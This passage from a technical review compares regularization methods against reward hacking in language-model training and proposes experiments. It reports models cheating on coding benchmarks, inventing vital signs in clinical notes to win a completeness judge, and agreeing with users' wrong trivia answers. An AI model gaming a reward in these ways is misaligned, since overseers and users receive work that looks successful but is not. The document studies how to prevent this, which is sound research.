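| KL penalty | Keeps its share of equally scored responses (experiment) | Helps only if β is large enough (derived) | Helps sometimes (experiment) | Limits it, along with good changes (derived) | Limits it, along with good changes (derived) |
| Entropy bonus | Can't single it out (derived) | Makes it more common while it is rare (derived) | Favours length unless corrected (derived) | Untested | Untested |
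| Length penalty | Helps only if the exploit is long (derived) | Helps only if the exploit is long (derived) | Helps if well tuned (experiment) | Helps if the error concerns length (experiment) | Helps if the error concerns length (derived) |
| Reward ensemble | Helps only if members disagree (derived) | Helps only if members disagree (derived) | Often fails (experiment) | Fails (experiment) | Helps only if members disagree (derived) |
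| Hidden-state penalty | IBL helps little (derived) | Helps if the exploit looks unusual inside the network (derived) | Shortens some responses (experiment) | Untested | Untested |
| Early stopping | Keeps its share under multiplicative updates (derived) | Helps if well timed (derived) | Untested | Needs an outside signal (derived) | Untested |

Only seven of the thirty cells are based on experiments. Most of those experiments studied errors that arose naturally, so several kinds of error may have been present at once.

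Any method that measures distance from the reference model has difficulty preventing exploits that are already common in that model's responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that a limit on KL divergence guarantees a low rate of exploits only if the reference model's rate is low. With a limit of 0.1 nats, an exploit can rise from 1% of responses to at most 8%, but from 30% to as much as 51%. IBL has a similar weakness because common exploits are among the reference responses from which it measures distance. If exploits make up a tenth of those responses, their average vector is at most 3 scaled units from the centre of the reference responses, however distinctive the exploits are. If they make up one in a million, the maximum is 1,000.

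Khalifa and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat from a few contaminated examples, and found two remedies that worked for common exploits. Penalizing detected cheating let the true reward keep improving throughout training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, increasing the penalty also cut cheating on two other coding benchmarks, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. On the unified account, filtering the data repairs the reference model and the penalty adds information that the reference model lacks, but both require someone to identify the cheating.

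*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that penalizing unfamiliar responses can help in an idealized version of best-of-n sampling. The theorem assumes a proxy that scores the relevant features correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones. Novelty is measured by one network's error in reproducing another's outputs. Subtracting this measure from the proxy improves the true reward of the chosen response by an amount that grows at least as fast as √log n. The result depends on novelty being a sign of error, but an unusually good answer can also be novel.

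Known features need continued attention during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a system that adds penalties for named behaviours during training introduced one for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45. Shared errors can also begin earlier, in the comparisons used to train the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that pooling raters' judgments shrinks their independent errors, but a systematic shift can persist and enter the reward model. Every member of an ensemble trained on those comparisons can then inherit the shift.

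### What should happen when developers combine methods

The account predicts that combining two methods should gain nothing beyond retuning one of them if they use the same information and their penalties have the same form. If they use different information, the combination should do better than either method alone, provided that each corrects errors the other misses.

The first prediction is exact for two KL penalties with the same reference model, since penalties of strength β₁ and β₂ add up to a single penalty of strength β₁ + β₂. It doesn't cover a KL penalty combined with a chi-squared penalty, because the two rise at different rates.

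*Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses a less obvious case, in which training punishes wrong answers but allows abstention, and the model can end up abstaining every time. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus should both pull the model back towards answering, but their pulls shrink in proportion to the probability of answering. If the reference model answers half the time and the trained model answers once in 22,000 attempts, each method at strength 1 pulls on the log-odds of answering with a force of only about 0.0005, so combining them barely helps. The swapped KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, pulls with a force of 0.5.

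The evidence on whether a KL penalty adds anything to early stopping is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no more true reward than an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence, as the first prediction would suggest if the two methods used the same information. But in the AlpacaFarm experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, every run used early stopping, and a tuned KL penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. The account can explain the difference, because Ackermann and colleagues chose the stopping point from win rates, which contain information that the KL penalty lacks. The penalty may also have changed the training path. But such explanations are too easy to find after the fact. To test the account, researchers would have to specify before the runs which information each method uses and whether the training paths will differ.

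The second prediction has somewhat better support. Coste and colleagues' ensemble with a small KL penalty did better than a single reward model with a retuned penalty, and EPPO beat InfoRM by more when it also used InfoRM as its reward model. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) also proves an error bound for KL-regularized learning of multi-step decisions from fixed data. The bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, but adding pessimism about uncertain values removes the exponential factor without changing the KL-regularized objective.

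Singhal and colleagues' length penalty is a counterexample to any simple version of this prediction. Their standard training already had a KL penalty, so the length penalty added new information. Yet on the one dataset where training with both penalties succeeded, it won fewer than half of its comparisons against standard training. Adding different information isn't enough if the developer weights it badly. Combining gradient regularization with a KL penalty would be another useful test, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report trying it.

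### The missing experiment

No published experiment compares all six methods on the same known errors. One could start from a gold reward and add a single planted error at a time to make five proxies:

- For a common exploit, fine-tune the reference model to give a recognizable wrong answer on a fifth of prompts, and have the proxy accept it.
- For a rare and extreme one, give an unusual phrase a very large bonus.
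- For a known feature, add a bonus for each token.
- For a shared error, put the same mistake into every ensemble member's training data.
- For a flat error, add a bonus that rises gradually with some other property, such as how formal the response is.

The experimenters could use the covariance formula to choose the sizes of these errors so that the predicted fall in true reward is the same for each at one chosen β. For very rare exploits, they would have to calculate the predicted fall from the planted probabilities, since ordinary sampling would miss the exploits. They should also vary how many prompts share an error. When Li and colleagues varied both this number and the checker's error rate, the number of prompts sharing an error explained 43% of the variance in how the error's odds changed, and the error rate explained 12%.

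Every method would need the same training algorithm, the same number of settings and the same number of gold labels for choosing among them. The KL penalty should go into the reward using the k₁ estimator, so that its gradient is correct. The experimenters would then compare true reward at matched KL divergence and at matched proxy reward, and record how often each policy produces the planted exploit.

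Pairs of methods should get no more tuning than single methods. With 25 settings each, three random seeds and five errors, the six methods would take at most 2,250 runs, and the fifteen possible pairs at most another 5,625. That many runs would be feasible for a small model but a lot for a large one. A smaller first round could test a KL penalty, an ensemble and their combination on two errors, one that all the ensemble's members share and one on which they disagree. The account predicts that the combination will beat a retuned KL penalty only on the error that causes disagreement. If the combination did equally well on the shared error, the account's emphasis on information would be wrong.

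### Repairing the reward with new labels

Developers can collect new human labels and repair a faulty proxy reward before training, rather than only limit the damage it does, but labels on typical responses may miss the problem. If a developer labels eight of the reference model's responses in the three-response example, the chance of including an exploit is 8%. If the eight responses come from the policy trained at β = 0.5, the chance is 99%. Correcting the exploit's score to −1 would then raise the true reward at that β from 0.05 to 0.92.

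Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, develop this idea into a method called envelope sampling. They begin with a bound. After the repair, the policy's shortfall on the KL-penalized true reward is at most

C · V / (2β)

Here V is the variance of the repaired proxy's errors on the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled responses. C measures how poorly that distribution can cover the policy's responses. It is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability of being selected for labelling, over all policies between the one trained on the repaired proxy and the one trained on the true reward.

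The developer doesn't know the true reward, so the method covers every reward within a chosen distance of the current proxy. For each response, it takes the highest probability that the response could get from training on any one of these rewards. Rescaling these maxima to add up to one gives the envelope, which minimizes the worst possible C. In practice, the developer trains a policy on the unrepaired proxy, samples from that policy, and keeps a larger fraction of its less probable responses. This requires an extra training run, and the method's guarantee depends on an assumption about the size of the proxy's errors that developers usually can't verify.

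In one experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A model judge scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the policy to invent vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for an expert reviewer. The researchers labelled eight notes, used another model to rewrite the judge's instructions based on those labels, and then trained the policy. The table gives results after 128 updates, averaged over three seeds.

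| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Reference model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the harm, but the reviewer rated the resulting notes barely higher than the untrained model's. The experiment used a language model's judgment as ground truth, so it can't show whether physicians would prefer the notes.

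A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question so they could calculate the KL optimum exactly. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against a judge that favoured agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model, the error rate was still above 33%. The same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model.

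Regularization is still needed after repair. The bound contains 1/β, so a developer who halves the penalty strength must at least halve the remaining error variance to keep the same guarantee. New labels also help only with errors that the labeller recognizes. If the labeller makes the same mistake as the proxy, choosing more carefully which responses to label won't correct it.
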